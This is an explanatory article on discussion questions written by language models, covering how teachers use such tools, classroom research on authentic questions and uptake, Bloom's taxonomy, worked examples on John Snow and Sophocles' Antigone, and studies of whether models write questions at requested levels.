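# Discussion Questions Written by Language Models: What Makes Them Productive and How They Can Mislead Students

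## What are generated discussion questions, and how are they used?

A discussion question is a question that a teacher gives students to talk or write about together, in class, in small groups or in an online forum. Teachers used to write their own or take them from textbooks. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many have had some of their questions written by language models, the kind of program that ChatGPT runs on, which produce text in reply to a written instruction. A generated question is one that a model has written, even if a teacher edits it before class. Software developers and researchers usually call the instruction a "prompt", which is confusing because many teachers use the same word for the discussion question.

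### Discussion questions and test items

A discussion question should give several people something to say to each other, whereas a test item measures what a student knows. A question that does one of these well often does the other badly.

A class might read about the London cholera outbreak of 1854, when the physician John Snow found that deaths clustered around a water pump on Broad Street and persuaded local officials to remove its handle. "Which pump did Snow suspect?" is a decent test question because it has one right answer, is quick to mark, and lets the teacher learn something from a wrong answer. It is nearly useless for discussion, because once one student answers correctly, the others have nothing to add. "Did the officials have enough evidence to remove the handle?" is harder to mark, but two students who understood the reading can disagree about it and then have to explain why.

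Teachers often describe this difference as one between closed questions, which have one acceptable answer or a short list of them, and open questions, which have several defensible answers. (Researchers also speak of authentic questions, for which the asker has no fixed answer in mind.) The grammar of a question doesn't reliably show whether it is open. The question about the officials' evidence can be answered yes or no, but it is still open. "What led Snow to suspect the pump?" looks open, but if the textbook lists his reasons, students will repeat the list. A teacher may still need one or two closed questions to make sure that everyone has the facts straight before the argument starts.

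### Bloom's taxonomy

In 1956, the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues published what became the usual scale for rating how demanding a question is. A 2001 revision gave its six levels the names that teachers and software now use.

| Level | What the student does | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recalls a fact | Which pump did Snow suspect? |
| Understand | Explains an idea | In your own words, why did the pattern of deaths point to the pump? |
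| Apply | Uses an idea in a new case | How could a town with a sudden cluster of stomach illness use Snow's method today? |
| Analyze | Takes an argument apart | Workers at a nearby brewery mostly escaped the disease. Which part of Snow's argument does that support? |
| Evaluate | Judges against a standard | Did the officials have enough evidence to remove the handle? |
| Create | Makes something new | Design a study that could have convinced Snow's critics. |

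Questions at the top three levels are called higher-order questions. The level describes the thinking a student has to do, so the same question can be at different levels in different classes. If the teacher explained on Monday why the evidence was good enough, an "evaluate" question about it on Tuesday only requires students to remember the explanation. A higher-order question also doesn't always start a discussion. A student can design a study alone, while an "understand" question can start a long argument if half the class has misread the passage.

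### Socratic questioning

Socratic questioning is a way of teaching that guides a learner through a series of questions about reasons, evidence and assumptions instead of giving answers. It is named after Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues asks people what courage or justice is and then questions their answers until they notice a problem.

Suppose a student says the officials were right because people were dying. The teacher asks how they could have known that water was the cause. The student mentions the deaths near the pump, and the teacher asks what pattern of deaths bad air, the leading theory at the time, would have produced. Each question depends on the answer before it (researchers call this uptake), so nobody can write the whole sequence in advance. A chatbot's questions can be Socratic in this sense, at least in form, but a printed list of five generated questions can't be, even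 if it is labeled Socratic.

### How a model turns a text into a question

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It learns to do this by training on an enormous amount of writing, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. When a teacher pastes in a passage and asks for five discussion questions, the software gives the model the passage and the request as one stretch of text. The model then assigns higher probabilities to words that fit both, such as "Why" or "How" at the start of a question and "Snow," "pump" and "handle" later in it. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the questions are complete. Many current models first write out some intermediate reasoning by the same process.

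None of these steps requires the passage to be true. Suppose it claims, as popular accounts often do, that removing the pump handle ended the outbreak. The question "Why did removing the handle end the outbreak so quickly?" would fit the passage. But Snow himself noted that new cases had already fallen sharply by then, so nobody could tell whether the water was still dangerous. A strong model may well have learned this in training, and many products can search the web, but the model can write five questions without using that knowledge or searching.

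The model also has no information about the class unless the request or attached material includes it. For example, the students may have argued about the same point last week, or several of them may still be learning English.

### Three ways the questions reach students

In the simplest arrangement, a teacher generates questions while planning and decides later which to use. A June 2025 MarketBeat news story describes how Sepúlveda, a teacher at a dual-language school in Dallas, used AI for a lesson on shapes and soccer. The AI suggested conversation starters, including "Why are those shapes important to the game?", and a project in which students would design their own field or stadium with rulers and protractors. A teacher working this way can drop a weak question before any student sees it. The same method can produce prequestions, which students try to answer before they study the material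 that answers them.

Course software such as Blackboard can also build the generator into the discussion board. Central Michigan University's instructor guide, *AI-Generated Discussion Prompts* (2023, last updated April 2024), describes the settings. The instructor types a description in keywords and can select existing course items for the generator to draw on. A menu sets the level on Bloom's taxonomy (the guide's examples are Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create), and the "Inspire Me!" option returns a mixture. A separate scale sets the complexity, and a checkbox controls whether the generator also writes a title. The instructor then reviews the results, selects what to add to the discussion, and can edit the wording afterwards.

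An instructor therefore has to approve every generated question before it enters the discussion, which is a sensible design. The menu has a setting for how hard students should think but none for what they might disagree about. Information about the particular class is included only if the instructor adds it to the description box. The guide's phrase "authentic discussion prompts" is product wording and doesn't mean that the asker has no fixed answer in mind.

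Arizona State University's *Discussion Prompt Generator*, which the university labels experimental, starts from the form of the discussion. Faculty members and instructional designers, who help build courses, can generate focal questions, structured debates, role plays or research-based discussions that fit the course's learning objectives. The university presents these as an alternative to the "post and reply" routine of online courses, where each student posts an answer and then comments on someone else's. A debate or role play gives students different positions to speak from, which more directly addresses the problem of a second speaker having nothing to add. The tool also writes sample student posts and a guide for the instructor on how to open, monitor, deepen and close the discussion. The sample posts seem to call for some care, since an instructor who has just read a generated example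 of a good answer may start to look for that answer from students.

In the third arrangement, a chatbot asks a student questions directly. SchoolAI, a company that sells AI tools to schools, offers chatbot activities called Spaces. The teacher supplies a title, a description, curriculum standards and instructions, and a chatbot named Dot holds the conversation within those limits. The company says Dot supports discussion, exploration and feedback. The teacher approves the instructions but not the individual questions, which the chatbot generates during the conversation. This is the only one of the three arrangements in which the next question can respond to what the student has just written. Because it usually involves one student and a chatbot, findings about it apply only partly to students talking with each other.

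### How many teachers do this

About six in ten US schoolteachers use AI for their work, and the share seems to have stopped growing. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026), a Gallup report, found that 59% of K-12 educators had used AI tools in the past year. *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It* (Utecht, 2026) gives the period as the 2025–26 school year. An earlier Gallup report, *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* (Malek Ash), put the share of teachers at six in ten for the year before, with 37% using AI at least monthly to prepare to teach. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) also reported that educators' use had held steady over the past year.

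Some estimates are much higher. According to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group, found that 85% of teachers used AI in 2024–25. Chance alone can't explain a gap of about 25 points, and the pollsters may have defined "use" differently.

Teachers who have used AI may not use it often. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 62% of the 545 US teachers polled in April and May 2026 had used AI for their work. Of those, 52% had used it to plan lessons or units and 69% to create study guides, quizzes or other classroom materials, or roughly 32% and 43% of all teachers. But in an average week, 44% of all teachers did not use it for planning or administrative work, and 74% did not use it during lessons.

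England shows a similar pattern. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reported results for November and December 2025 from Teacher Tapp, an app that surveys teachers daily. Among teachers who had used AI for schoolwork, 54% had used it for lesson planning, 50% for quizzes and only 11% for delivering lessons. Of all teachers, 14% had used it to plan their most recent lesson, nearly all of them for only part of the plan. On these figures, most generated questions probably reach students through a teacher's preparation. Usage logs also support this. GovTech reported on a Stanford University study of 9,000 US teachers who joined SchoolAI in August and September 2024, in which regular users relied more on tools for teachers than on chatbots for students.

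It is harder to establish how many teachers generate discussion questions in particular. Ipsos didn't offer that option, so teachers who do this are counted under "classroom materials". Records of what teachers type provide better evidence. *Decoding Instructional Dialogue* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 13,071 conversations from May 2025 on Colleague AI, a platform for teachers that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. Teachers' messages concerned planning in 63.8% of conversations and "Inquiry and Deep Questions" in 13.2%. With the AI's replies included, the second figure rose to 28.9%. Apparently, many of these questions appear unrequested in replies about something else, such as a lesson plan.

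These percentages are rough. Claude 3.5 Haiku assigned the labels, and its agreement with people who independently labeled the same teacher messages was modest. It scored 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while two people agreed with each other at 0.59. The model also tended to apply broader labels than people did, so 13.2% may be somewhat high. The label covers inquiry in general, so it could include requests for research tasks.

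*How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*, by Martinez Claeys, Ribeiro and colleagues, analyzed logs from about 87,000 of the platform's most active US educators between May 2023 and November 2025. MagicSchool's Text Dependent Questions tool belongs to a group of tools that together made up 7% of all interactions, so its own share was at most 7%. The general-purpose assistant accounted for about 18% of conversations, and teachers can also request questions there.

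The preference for a general assistant is stronger elsewhere. Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *What K–12 Educators Are Actually Prompting to AI*, examined over 150,000 requests that more than 4,400 teachers wrote in October 2024, and found that most teachers relied on one assistant rather than on specialized tools. Wespieser found that general products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot also dominate in England. An ordinary chat box has no menu for choosing a Bloom level or a format such as debate or role play, so teachers have to specify these in the request.

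## What makes a discussion question productive?

A teacher who asks an ordinary chatbot for discussion questions has to know what to request. The best guidance comes from research on what teachers asked in class and what students did next, nearly all of it older than ChatGPT. The teachers in these studies asked their own questions aloud. A generated question with the same wording would probably work about as well if the same teacher asked it, but these studies can't confirm that, and the teachers were effective partly because they listened to the answers.

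### Authentic questions and uptake

Most questions in school are test questions. Two other kinds do more to start a discussion: authentic questions, where the teacher has no fixed answer in mind, and uptake, which builds on a student's reply. If a student objects that John Snow was only guessing about the pump, the teacher could use uptake by asking, "What would have turned his guess into proof?" Replying "Good point. And what year was this?" would not be uptake, because the question doesn't build on the objection.

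Martin Nystrand, an education researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked with Adam Gamoran and others to observe hundreds of lessons in American eighth- and ninth-grade English classes, where students are about 13 to 15. They recorded the proportion of authentic questions, the proportion of uptake and the time spent in discussion, which they defined as an open exchange of ideas among several people lasting more than 30 seconds. Nystrand (2006) reported in *Research on the Role of Classroom Discourse as It Affects Reading Comprehension* that students in the classes that scored well on these measures remembered their reading better, understood it in more depth and responded more fully to it as literature. The better recall is surprising, since drilling students on the textbook is supposed to help them remember it.

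Discussion averaged only 15 seconds a day in one group of 58 ninth-grade classes. That seems unlikely to improve a student's reading, so the measures may reflect something broader about those classes, such as whether the teacher treats students' ideas as worth having. This is close to Nystrand's own explanation, that teachers' questions and their responses to students shape what a class counts as knowledge. Applebee, Langer, Nystrand and Gamoran got largely the same result when they spent a year studying 64 English classes, with 974 students in all, at middle and high schools across five states. After controlling for students' fall performance and backgrounds, they found higher achievement where discussion was combined with high academic demands. But statistical controls can't fully separate the effect of good questions from the effect of good teachers, who may ask more good questions.

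Another study by Nystrand's group is more useful for judging single questions, because it looked at what followed them. The researchers analyzed more than 33,000 "question events" (a question and the exchange around it) from over 200 English and social studies classrooms in 25 Midwestern schools. They used a method sociologists use to study the timing of marriages and divorces to estimate how each kind of question changed the chance that a routine question-and-answer session would turn into a discussion. Authentic questions and uptake both raised that chance, and questions from students raised it most. Several of these moves together raised it more than one alone. The researchers noted that starting a discussion may take more than one or two tries.

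These findings make a list of five generated questions look less promising, even if all five are good. A teacher who works down the list changes the subject after every answer and never follows anything up. Nystrand criticized this habit long before software made it easy. He argued that teachers who decide the sequence of questions and the acceptable answers before class leave themselves no room to respond. Asking one generated question and spending ten minutes following up on the answers would be closer to what his group observed. The result for student questions also suggests giving students a weak generated question and having them write a better one instead of answering it.

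Whether a question is authentic depends on the asker, so the term is awkward to apply to generated questions. "Did the officials have enough evidence to remove the handle?" is authentic if the teacher would accept a well-argued yes or no. It becomes a test question if the teacher is waiting for "no", or marks students' responses against an answer the software supplied. A model can therefore write a question suitable for authentic use, but how the teacher handles the answers determines whether it is authentic.

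Some researchers define authentic questions by their results rather than the asker's intentions. *Authentic questions as prompts for productive and constructive sequences* counts a question as authentic if several students take part in the discussion and produce complex arguments. This definition is sensible for studying transcripts, but it's less helpful for choosing a question before a lesson, because a teacher can't apply it until the lesson is over.

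In *What the discourse tells us*, Soter, Wilkinson and colleagues analyzed students' small-group discussions of texts and concluded that authentic questions and uptake may be useful signs of a productive discussion, along with long explanations and frequent reasoning words (presumably words like "because" and "if"). The reasoning was richest when students examined a text critically rather than mainly expressing their responses to it, although an emotional connection to the text seemed to help. "How did this chapter make you feel?" is a very authentic question, but it may need a second question that sends students back to the chapter.

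### Does more talk mean more understanding?

Teachers often judge a discussion by how many students spoke, and online courses can count posts automatically. The main evidence against relying on such counts is *Examining the Effects of Classroom Discussion on Students' Comprehension of Text*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Murphy, Wilkinson and colleagues. It statistically pooled results from many studies to compare established approaches to running discussions. Several approaches got students talking much more and teachers much less, and several substantially improved comprehension of the text. But more student talk did not necessarily bring better comprehension. Few of the approaches improved critical thinking and reasoning, which is what many teachers hope to get from discussion.

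Most of the studies involved students in grades four to six, so the results may not apply to a university seminar. The researchers also compared whole approaches, each with its own training and routines, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of a question's wording.

Nystrand described an earlier report from the same project, covering 49 studies. In the most productive discussions, the teacher kept considerable control over the text and the topic, while students had a lot of freedom to interpret the text and time to develop their ideas. The benefits were strong for students of average and below-average ability, so there is no good reason to reserve open questions for the top group. These findings suggest that a question should direct students to a specific passage but let them reach their own conclusions about it. "What do you think about justice?" is too open because it doesn't refer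 to a passage.

### The dispute over higher-order questions

The usual advice is to ask more questions from the upper levels of Bloom's taxonomy, and course software builds that advice into its menus. Teachers ask few such questions. Gall (1984), in *Synthesis of Research on Teachers' Questioning*, estimated that about 60% of classroom questions require recall, 20% require thought, and 20% deal with procedure. Researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether students learn more when teachers change this mix.

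In 1979 Philip Winne reviewed 18 experiments and concluded that it made little difference whether teachers asked mostly factual or mostly higher-order questions. Two years later Redfield and Rousseau reviewed the same 18 experiments plus two more and concluded that asking mostly higher-order questions improved achievement.

The reviewers had combined the results differently. Winne used the voting method, counting how many experiments favored each side and how many showed no clear difference. This method discards weak evidence. Suppose ten small experiments each find a slight advantage for higher-order questions, but none of the advantages is large enough to rule out chance. The count would be ten results of "no difference", although ten slight advantages in the same direction are unlikely to be luck. Redfield and Rousseau used meta-analysis, which can detect this pattern because it averages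 the sizes of the differences, but one or two extremely large results can inflate the average.

A later synthesis of 14 studies reached a result between the two. It used the median, which extreme results barely affect, and found a small positive effect, well below Redfield and Rousseau's estimate. It didn't rule out larger effects, but nobody had yet demonstrated them. A small average benefit is probably the best summary of these experiments.

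That average seems to hide differences between students. Barak Rosenshine had reviewed three large studies and found that children learned best from narrow factual questions with immediate feedback. Gall pointed out that all three involved disadvantaged children in the primary grades, while Redfield and Rousseau's experiments covered a much wider range of ages and abilities. Gall suggested emphasizing factual questions for disadvantaged young children and higher-order questions for students of average and high ability, especially in high school. His explanation is plausible, but he based it on a comparison of reviews that also differed in other ways.

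Cotton's *Classroom Questioning*, a 1988 review of 37 research documents, similarly found that higher-order questions were not "categorically better". Young children learned more from factual questions, and most older classes did best with a mixture. Secondary students gained when teachers raised the share of higher-order questions well above the usual 20%. Among older students, raising it to half or more was also associated with longer answers, more exchanges between students and more student questions. Of the evidence in this dispute, this last finding is the most relevant to discussion, and it favors higher-order questions.

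In two experiments that Gall described, however, classes in which 50% of the questions were higher-order learned less than classes in which the share was much lower or much higher. Gall thought that students in the evenly mixed classes might not have known whether they were supposed to memorize the facts or think about them. If he was right, asking a few quick factual questions before the discussion would work better than alternating between the two.

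The results are weak partly because a question's level doesn't determine the level of the answer. Several studies found that only about half of students' answers matched the level of the question. In two of them, a third to a half of the mismatched answers were at a lower level, which would be roughly a sixth to a quarter of all answers. A student can respond to "Evaluate the officials' decision" by repeating a sentence from the textbook. Students can also answer a simple question with more thought than it requires.

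The result also depends on how researchers test learning. In an article for ASCD, an association for educators, the psychologist Pooja Agarwal described a 2019 study in which middle-school and college students took quizzes with factual questions, higher-order questions or both. In the experiments with college students, they did best on a test two days later when their practice questions were the same type as those on the test. Which type is better therefore depends on what students should be able to do afterwards. Agarwal's higher-order category also started at "understand", lower than the usual cutoff, and students answered the quizzes without discussion.

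Some claims are much more dramatic. *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* (Uçar, Aldabe and colleagues, 2026) repeats two percentages from a 1998 article by Savage for how much students retain from factual and from higher-order questions. It gives no sample, test or time interval for these figures. A retention percentage means very little without those details, so teachers should ignore these figures unless someone produces the data.

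The experiments in this dispute mostly concerned recitation, in which the teacher asks a question, one student answers and the teacher moves on, so they are weak evidence about what gets students talking to each other.

### Five tests for a discussion question

A teacher can check a question on paper with five tests. They differ a good deal in how much evidence supports them.

1. Could two students who understood the material defend different answers? This is the best-supported test, because it is the nearest thing to authenticity that a teacher can check in advance, and authentic questions made discussion more likely in Nystrand's classrooms. It is also where experts agree most readily. Howe et al. identified five themes that recur in proposals for better classroom talk, and the first was asking open questions that allow several answers.

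2. Do students have the evidence they need, in the reading or in what they already know? This rests mainly on practitioners' judgement. It fits the finding that productive discussions stayed close to a text, and Gall noted that students can't form an answer without relevant information in memory or in front of them. But those are reasons to expect the test to work, which is different from having tried it.

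3. Does a student have a reason to listen to the others? This is also judgement. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that people learn by having to explain and defend a position, and some studies of group work fit that idea. In one, with 58 twelfth-graders, small-group discussion helped students understand essays better than a lecture or a whole-class discussion did. That study compared formats, though, and the test is about wording.

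4. Is it hard enough to need discussion, but within the class's reach? Here the evidence is partial. Van den Branden found that discussion improved reading comprehension when students worked together on passages they found difficult, and that this helped second-language speakers as well as native speakers. The reviews of higher-order questions show that the right difficulty varies with age. None of this gives a teacher a number to aim for. Time matters as well: Cotton found that teachers typically waited a second or less for an answer, and that with higher-order questions students did better the longer the teacher waited.

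5. Is everything the question takes for granted true? The classroom studies didn't examine this, perhaps because teachers who know their material rarely ask questions with false presuppositions. The case for the test is simple logic, since students can't give a sound explanation of something that never happened. Generated questions make it more pressing.

No trial seems to have compared questions that meet all five criteria with questions that fail some, so the list is better for catching weak questions than for scoring good ones.

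### Four questions about *Antigone*

Sophocles' play *Antigone* begins after two brothers have killed each other in a war over the city of Thebes. Creon, the new king, forbids anyone to bury Polyneices, the brother who attacked the city. His sister Antigone buries him anyway, and Creon condemns her to death. Her sister Ismene, who had refused to help with the burial, then offers to share the blame, but Antigone won't let her.

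Here are four questions a class might get about the play. The last is a teacher's reply to a student who answered the third with, "Yes, because Ismene didn't do it, so it would be a lie."

| Question | Different answers? | Evidence available? | Reason to listen? | Right difficulty? | Presuppositions true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose body does Creon forbid anyone to bury? | No | Yes | No | Too easy to need discussion | Yes |
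| Analyze how Creon's pride causes his downfall. | Hardly | Yes | Hardly | Yes, for most classes | Open to dispute |
| Antigone won't let Ismene share the blame. Is she right to refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the scene at hand | Yes |
| If Antigone only cares about the truth, why does she tell Ismene to save herself? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harder | Partly |

The first question is fine as a check before the discussion, and a class that has mixed up the two brothers needs it. Once someone answers "Polyneices", students have nothing left to discuss about it.

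The second question requires little analysis, although it sounds much more demanding and software that classifies questions by their verbs would probably label it "analyze". It already states that Creon falls because of his pride, so students only have to collect examples. They will mention that he dismisses his son Haemon and insults the prophet Tiresias, and later speakers will repeat the same list.

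The question assumes the pride reading, which has good support, since the chorus ends the play with a warning about proud people's boasts. Still, a student could argue that Creon starts with a reasonable concern for a city that has just survived an attack, or that the disaster comes from bad timing, and the question leaves no room for either argument. A better version would use a detail that the pride reading doesn't settle. When Creon finally gives in, the chorus tells him to free Antigone and bury Polyneices. He buries Polyneices first, and by the time he reaches Antigone she is dead. Asking "Does the order in which Creon does these things change how much you blame him?" gives the class something to argue about, and students can still defend the pride reading.

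Students can disagree about the third question and find support for either side in one short scene. Antigone may be right that Ismene has no claim to an act she refused to take part in, but she may also be cruel, because she responds with contempt when Ismene offers to die with her. A student who noticed only the first point can learn from hearing the second. The teacher has to be willing to accept either answer. If the teacher praises every "yes" and sighs at every "no", students will soon realize that the question has an expected answer.

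The fourth question is an example of uptake. It builds on the student's reason by testing it against another line from the same scene. Other students can join in without starting a new topic. They might argue that Antigone is protecting her sister, or that "save yourself" is a sneer at someone who chose safety. This question is harder than the third because students have to keep both a classmate's argument and a line of the play in mind, so the teacher may want to write the line on the board.

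The wording also slightly misstates the student's claim, which was that sharing the blame would be a lie, not that Antigone cares only about the truth. Teachers often make this mistake when they improvise, and a student may then defend a claim they never made. "You said it would be a lie. How does that fit with her telling Ismene to save herself?" keeps to what the student said and passes all five tests.

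## Do models write deep questions, or questions that only sound deep?

A careful reader can see in about a minute that "Analyze how Creon's pride causes his downfall" involves little analysis, but researchers with thousands of generated questions can't spend that long on each. They usually assign each question a level of Bloom's taxonomy, then check whether the level is high or matches the one they requested.

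Their results seem to conflict. In the largest of these studies, models that missed the requested level tended to write questions above it. In others, chatbots given an ordinary request produced mainly recall and routine exercises. These results could both be right, since a model might overshoot when asked for a simple question but still choose simple tasks when no level is named. However, the level labels are unreliable because they depend heavily on a question's verb, and none of these researchers watched a class discuss the questions.

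### How far questions land from the requested level

In *From Memorization to Creation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models write 20,700 questions. Five were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the sixth was a commercial model, Spark3.5-Max. All six are much less capable than the leading chatbots of late 2026, so the study's exact figures may not apply to those chatbots.

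Each time, the model received an existing question and had to write a new one on the same topic at the same Bloom level. Most of the questions (16,872) were about data structures in computer science, while 2,628 were about school mathematics and 1,200 about social science. They were more like homework and exam questions than discussion questions.

The researchers compared two kinds of request. In the chain-of-thought request, which has the model work in steps, they told it to identify the example's topic and level before writing. In the fine-grained request, they gave it the topic and level.

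After discarding unusable questions, the researchers scored the rest with two measures. Category consistency is the share of questions that match the intended level. The cognitive shift score is the average distance from that level, with the levels numbered from 1 (remember) to 6 (create).

Suppose a teacher requests five questions at level 4, "analyze", and gets questions at levels 4, 5, 6, 2 and 4. Two of the five match the requested level, so consistency is 0.4. The questions are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 0 levels away from the request, which adds up to 5, so the shift score is 5 ÷ 5 = 1.0.

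The score doesn't reflect direction, so five questions that were all one level too low would also score 1.0. Wang and colleagues therefore also sorted the misses into three types. A leap is two or more levels too high, a regression is two or more levels too low, and a drift is one level off in either direction. In the example, the level 6 question is a leap, the level 2 question is a regression, and the level 5 question is a drift.

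In computer science, consistency was 32% to 40% with the chain-of-thought request and 36% to 58% with the fine-grained request. Even when the request specified the level, most models missed it about half the time or more.

Leaps were the most common kind of miss for all six models. They made up 38% to 55% of misses with the chain-of-thought request and 53% to 65% with the fine-grained one. Given the mix of requested levels, if the misses had fallen at random on the other five levels, about 32% would have been leaps and 36% regressions. By these labels, the models tended to overshoot the requested level.

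Wang and colleagues report that the fine-grained request raised InternLM3-8B's proportion of higher-order output by 11.53%, but that figure is the rise in leaps as a share of the misses, and there were fewer misses. As a share of all usable questions, leaps rose only from about 36% to 37%. For Qwen2.5-7B, they fell from about 31% to 24%. Naming the level doesn't seem to make models write more higher-order questions in general.

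The upward lean was also weaker in social science, where two of the six models produced more regressions than leaps with the chain-of-thought request, although each model wrote only 100 questions per request. All the mathematics questions were meant for the "apply" level, and the researchers did not report how many reached it.

The study's repetitiveness figures measure how often a model's questions were too similar to the example it had received. For Qwen2.5-7B's computer science questions, the share fell from about a quarter with the chain-of-thought request to 1% with the fine-grained request. The other models had less room to improve, and Spark3.5-Max became slightly more repetitive.

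This check compared each question only with its own example, so a model could pass it while writing the same new question over and over. It also counted a question as new if its Bloom level differed from the example's, which rewards a model for missing its target. The researchers accept "Explain the concept of a binary search tree and provide an example" as a valid variation on "What is a binary search tree?", though a student could answer both with nearly the same paragraph.

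### Why other studies found the questions too easy

Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, examined what a busy teacher might get from a short request. In August 2024 they had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot write 310 lesson plans for Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics standards. They had asked ten local history teachers what they would type, and most of the answers were broad. The researchers' basic request was "Write a lesson plan for", followed by the name of the standard.

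They then labeled the 2,230 activities in the plans.

| Bloom level | Activities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 1,010 | 45% |
| Understand | 462 | 21% |
| Apply | 545 | 24% |
| Analyze | 85 | 4% |
| Evaluate | 31 | 1% |
| Create | 98 | 4% |

About 90% of the activities were at the lower three levels. Requesting a "highly interactive" lesson barely changed this.

The figures are a poor measure of how much good discussion the plans contained. Many of the "remember" activities were presentations by the teacher, or icebreakers such as "What do you know about elections in the United States?" The researchers also classed a debate on a civil rights issue as "apply" because the teacher assigned the issue, though the debate might well have been the liveliest part of the lesson.

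Gemini could write demanding tasks, but it mostly left them for after the lesson, when students have nobody to discuss them with. In its plans, 85% of the extension activities were higher-order, compared with 9% of the activities for class time.

Models also tend toward safe material when they write questions from a passage. In *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 256 Wikipedia passages to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, and asked for four questions on each without specifying a type. Between 27% and 45% of the questions called for a description or explanation, and another 18% to 31% for a specific fact. Only about 1% involved a comparison.

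The models wrote descriptive questions far more often than the people in the study did, but those people had written trivia and puzzle questions with answers of about two words. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models' questions call for more explanation than teachers' do. The passage usually contained a satisfactory answer, so many of the descriptive questions probably required students to find an explanation rather than work one out.

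More recent models still have this problem in mathematics. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared practice problems from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 1,477 from a respected school curriculum. Computation problems made up 81% of the generated set and 49% of the human one. Fewer than 1% of the generated problems required students to analyze someone's reasoning, and fewer than 1% required them to connect different representations, such as an equation and its graph. An analysis problem such as "Jana says 4(x + 3) = 4x + 3. Explain the mistake" would suit a discussion much better than another equation to solve.

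Differences between models don't explain the conflict very well. The results showing low-level questions come from strong models as well as older ones, while the results leaning toward higher-level questions come mostly from small models. Subject probably has some influence, since half of the curriculum's own practice problems were also computation. But the civics lesson plans still came out low, even though civics offers plenty to argue about.

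Differences in what the models were asked to do are a better explanation. Wang and colleagues supplied an example and asked for questions at the same level, whereas the researchers who found low levels didn't specify one. There is also evidence that models can write at different levels on request. In *Automated Educational Question Generation at Different Bloom's Skill Levels*, Scaria, Chenna and Subramani (2024) asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for 2,550 data science questions, with equal numbers at every level. Two experts judged 78% of the questions to be good and placed 66% of those at the intended level. The share of good questions at the intended level rose to 76% when the request included step-by-step instructions and an explanation of the levels, but fell to 51% with the longest and most detailed request. Teachers who rated questions for Uçar and colleagues also found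 that some requests produced higher-order questions more reliably than others.

These studies also use different standards for "too high" and "too low." Wang and colleagues count a question as too high if it goes well beyond the requested level, even if the request was for simple recall. Trust and colleagues call the lesson plans low because civics teaching should involve more analysis and judgment. To find out how much each factor matters, researchers would have to give the same models requests with and without a stated level, in several subjects, and have the same people label all the results. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

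### Labels that follow the verb

Bloom's taxonomy comes with lists of typical verbs, such as "list" for remembering and "critique" for evaluating, which are useful for writing objectives but unreliable for judging questions. In Wang and colleagues' computer science set, a verb list determined the level of each example, and therefore the target level. Older OpenAI models such as GPT-4o-mini then labeled the generated questions. When a question missed its target, the model may have written the wrong kind of question, or the verb list and the rating models may only have classified a verb differently.

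Wang and colleagues had experts check the automatic judgments on the social science questions. The experts agreed with those judgments 98% of the time on whether a question was readable and 96% on whether students could answer it, but only 47% on its Bloom level. With agreement that low, a consistency of 58% is hard to interpret. The researchers suspect that models classify questions by shallow cues such as trigger verbs, which would be a problem for their study because it relied on automatic labels.

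A biased rater can also make questions seem to drift from the requested level when they don't. Scaria and colleagues gave Gemini Pro the same instructions as their experts, and it placed most of the questions at "apply" or "analyze". It rated only 19% to 54% of the good questions as being at the intended level, depending on the model and request. If a model writes a recall question as requested and the rater labels it "analyze", the question appears to be three levels too high. Wang and colleagues used different raters, so this doesn't prove that the upward drift they found is an illusion. Still, it is a good reason to want human labels before worrying that models write questions that are too demanding for students.

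Stronger raters match the labels more closely, partly by learning the habits of the people who assigned them. Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, tested GPT-5 on five collections of labeled questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.71 to 0.76 without help and 0.76 to 0.84 when given examples and verbs that experts had chosen for each collection. Older classifiers trained on one collection scored about 0.25 lower, on average, when tested on another. Teachers evidently separate the levels differently, and a verb list helps a model follow a particular teacher's habits.

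Having several models vote may not fix this. In *How Do I ...?* (2026), a study of questions that students typed to chatbots, eleven model raters agreed with one another somewhat more than human experts did, but their shared labels differed from the humans' readings. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) had models label what tutors were doing in short remarks. The models did fairly well on praise, which has obvious wording such as "Great job!", but performed close to chance on several categories that depend on the tutor's intention. Neither study used generated questions, but a Bloom label also depends on what the students already know, not just on the wording.

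Careful human raters can judge an activity by the work it requires, even when its verb suggests something else. Trust and colleagues ignored the chatbots' verbs whenever they didn't fit the work, and noted that many activities told students to "analyze" when they would only be explaining or applying something. A program that counted verbs would have rated the same lesson plans higher. This difference in labeling may explain part of the gap between the "too high" and "too low" results.

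Automatic labels can be good enough for simpler judgments. When Tan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 sort mathematics problems by what students had to do, its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The researchers gave it a detailed codebook, and "solve this equation" is much easier to recognize than "evaluate".

### How a shallow question earns a high label

The question "Analyze why Snow's convincing evidence convinced the officials" is circular, because the word "convincing" already gives the reason. This is easy to miss because the question is clear, stays on topic and starts with a higher-order verb. A student can reply that the evidence was very strong, and the class will have learned nothing about why a map of deaths should persuade anyone.

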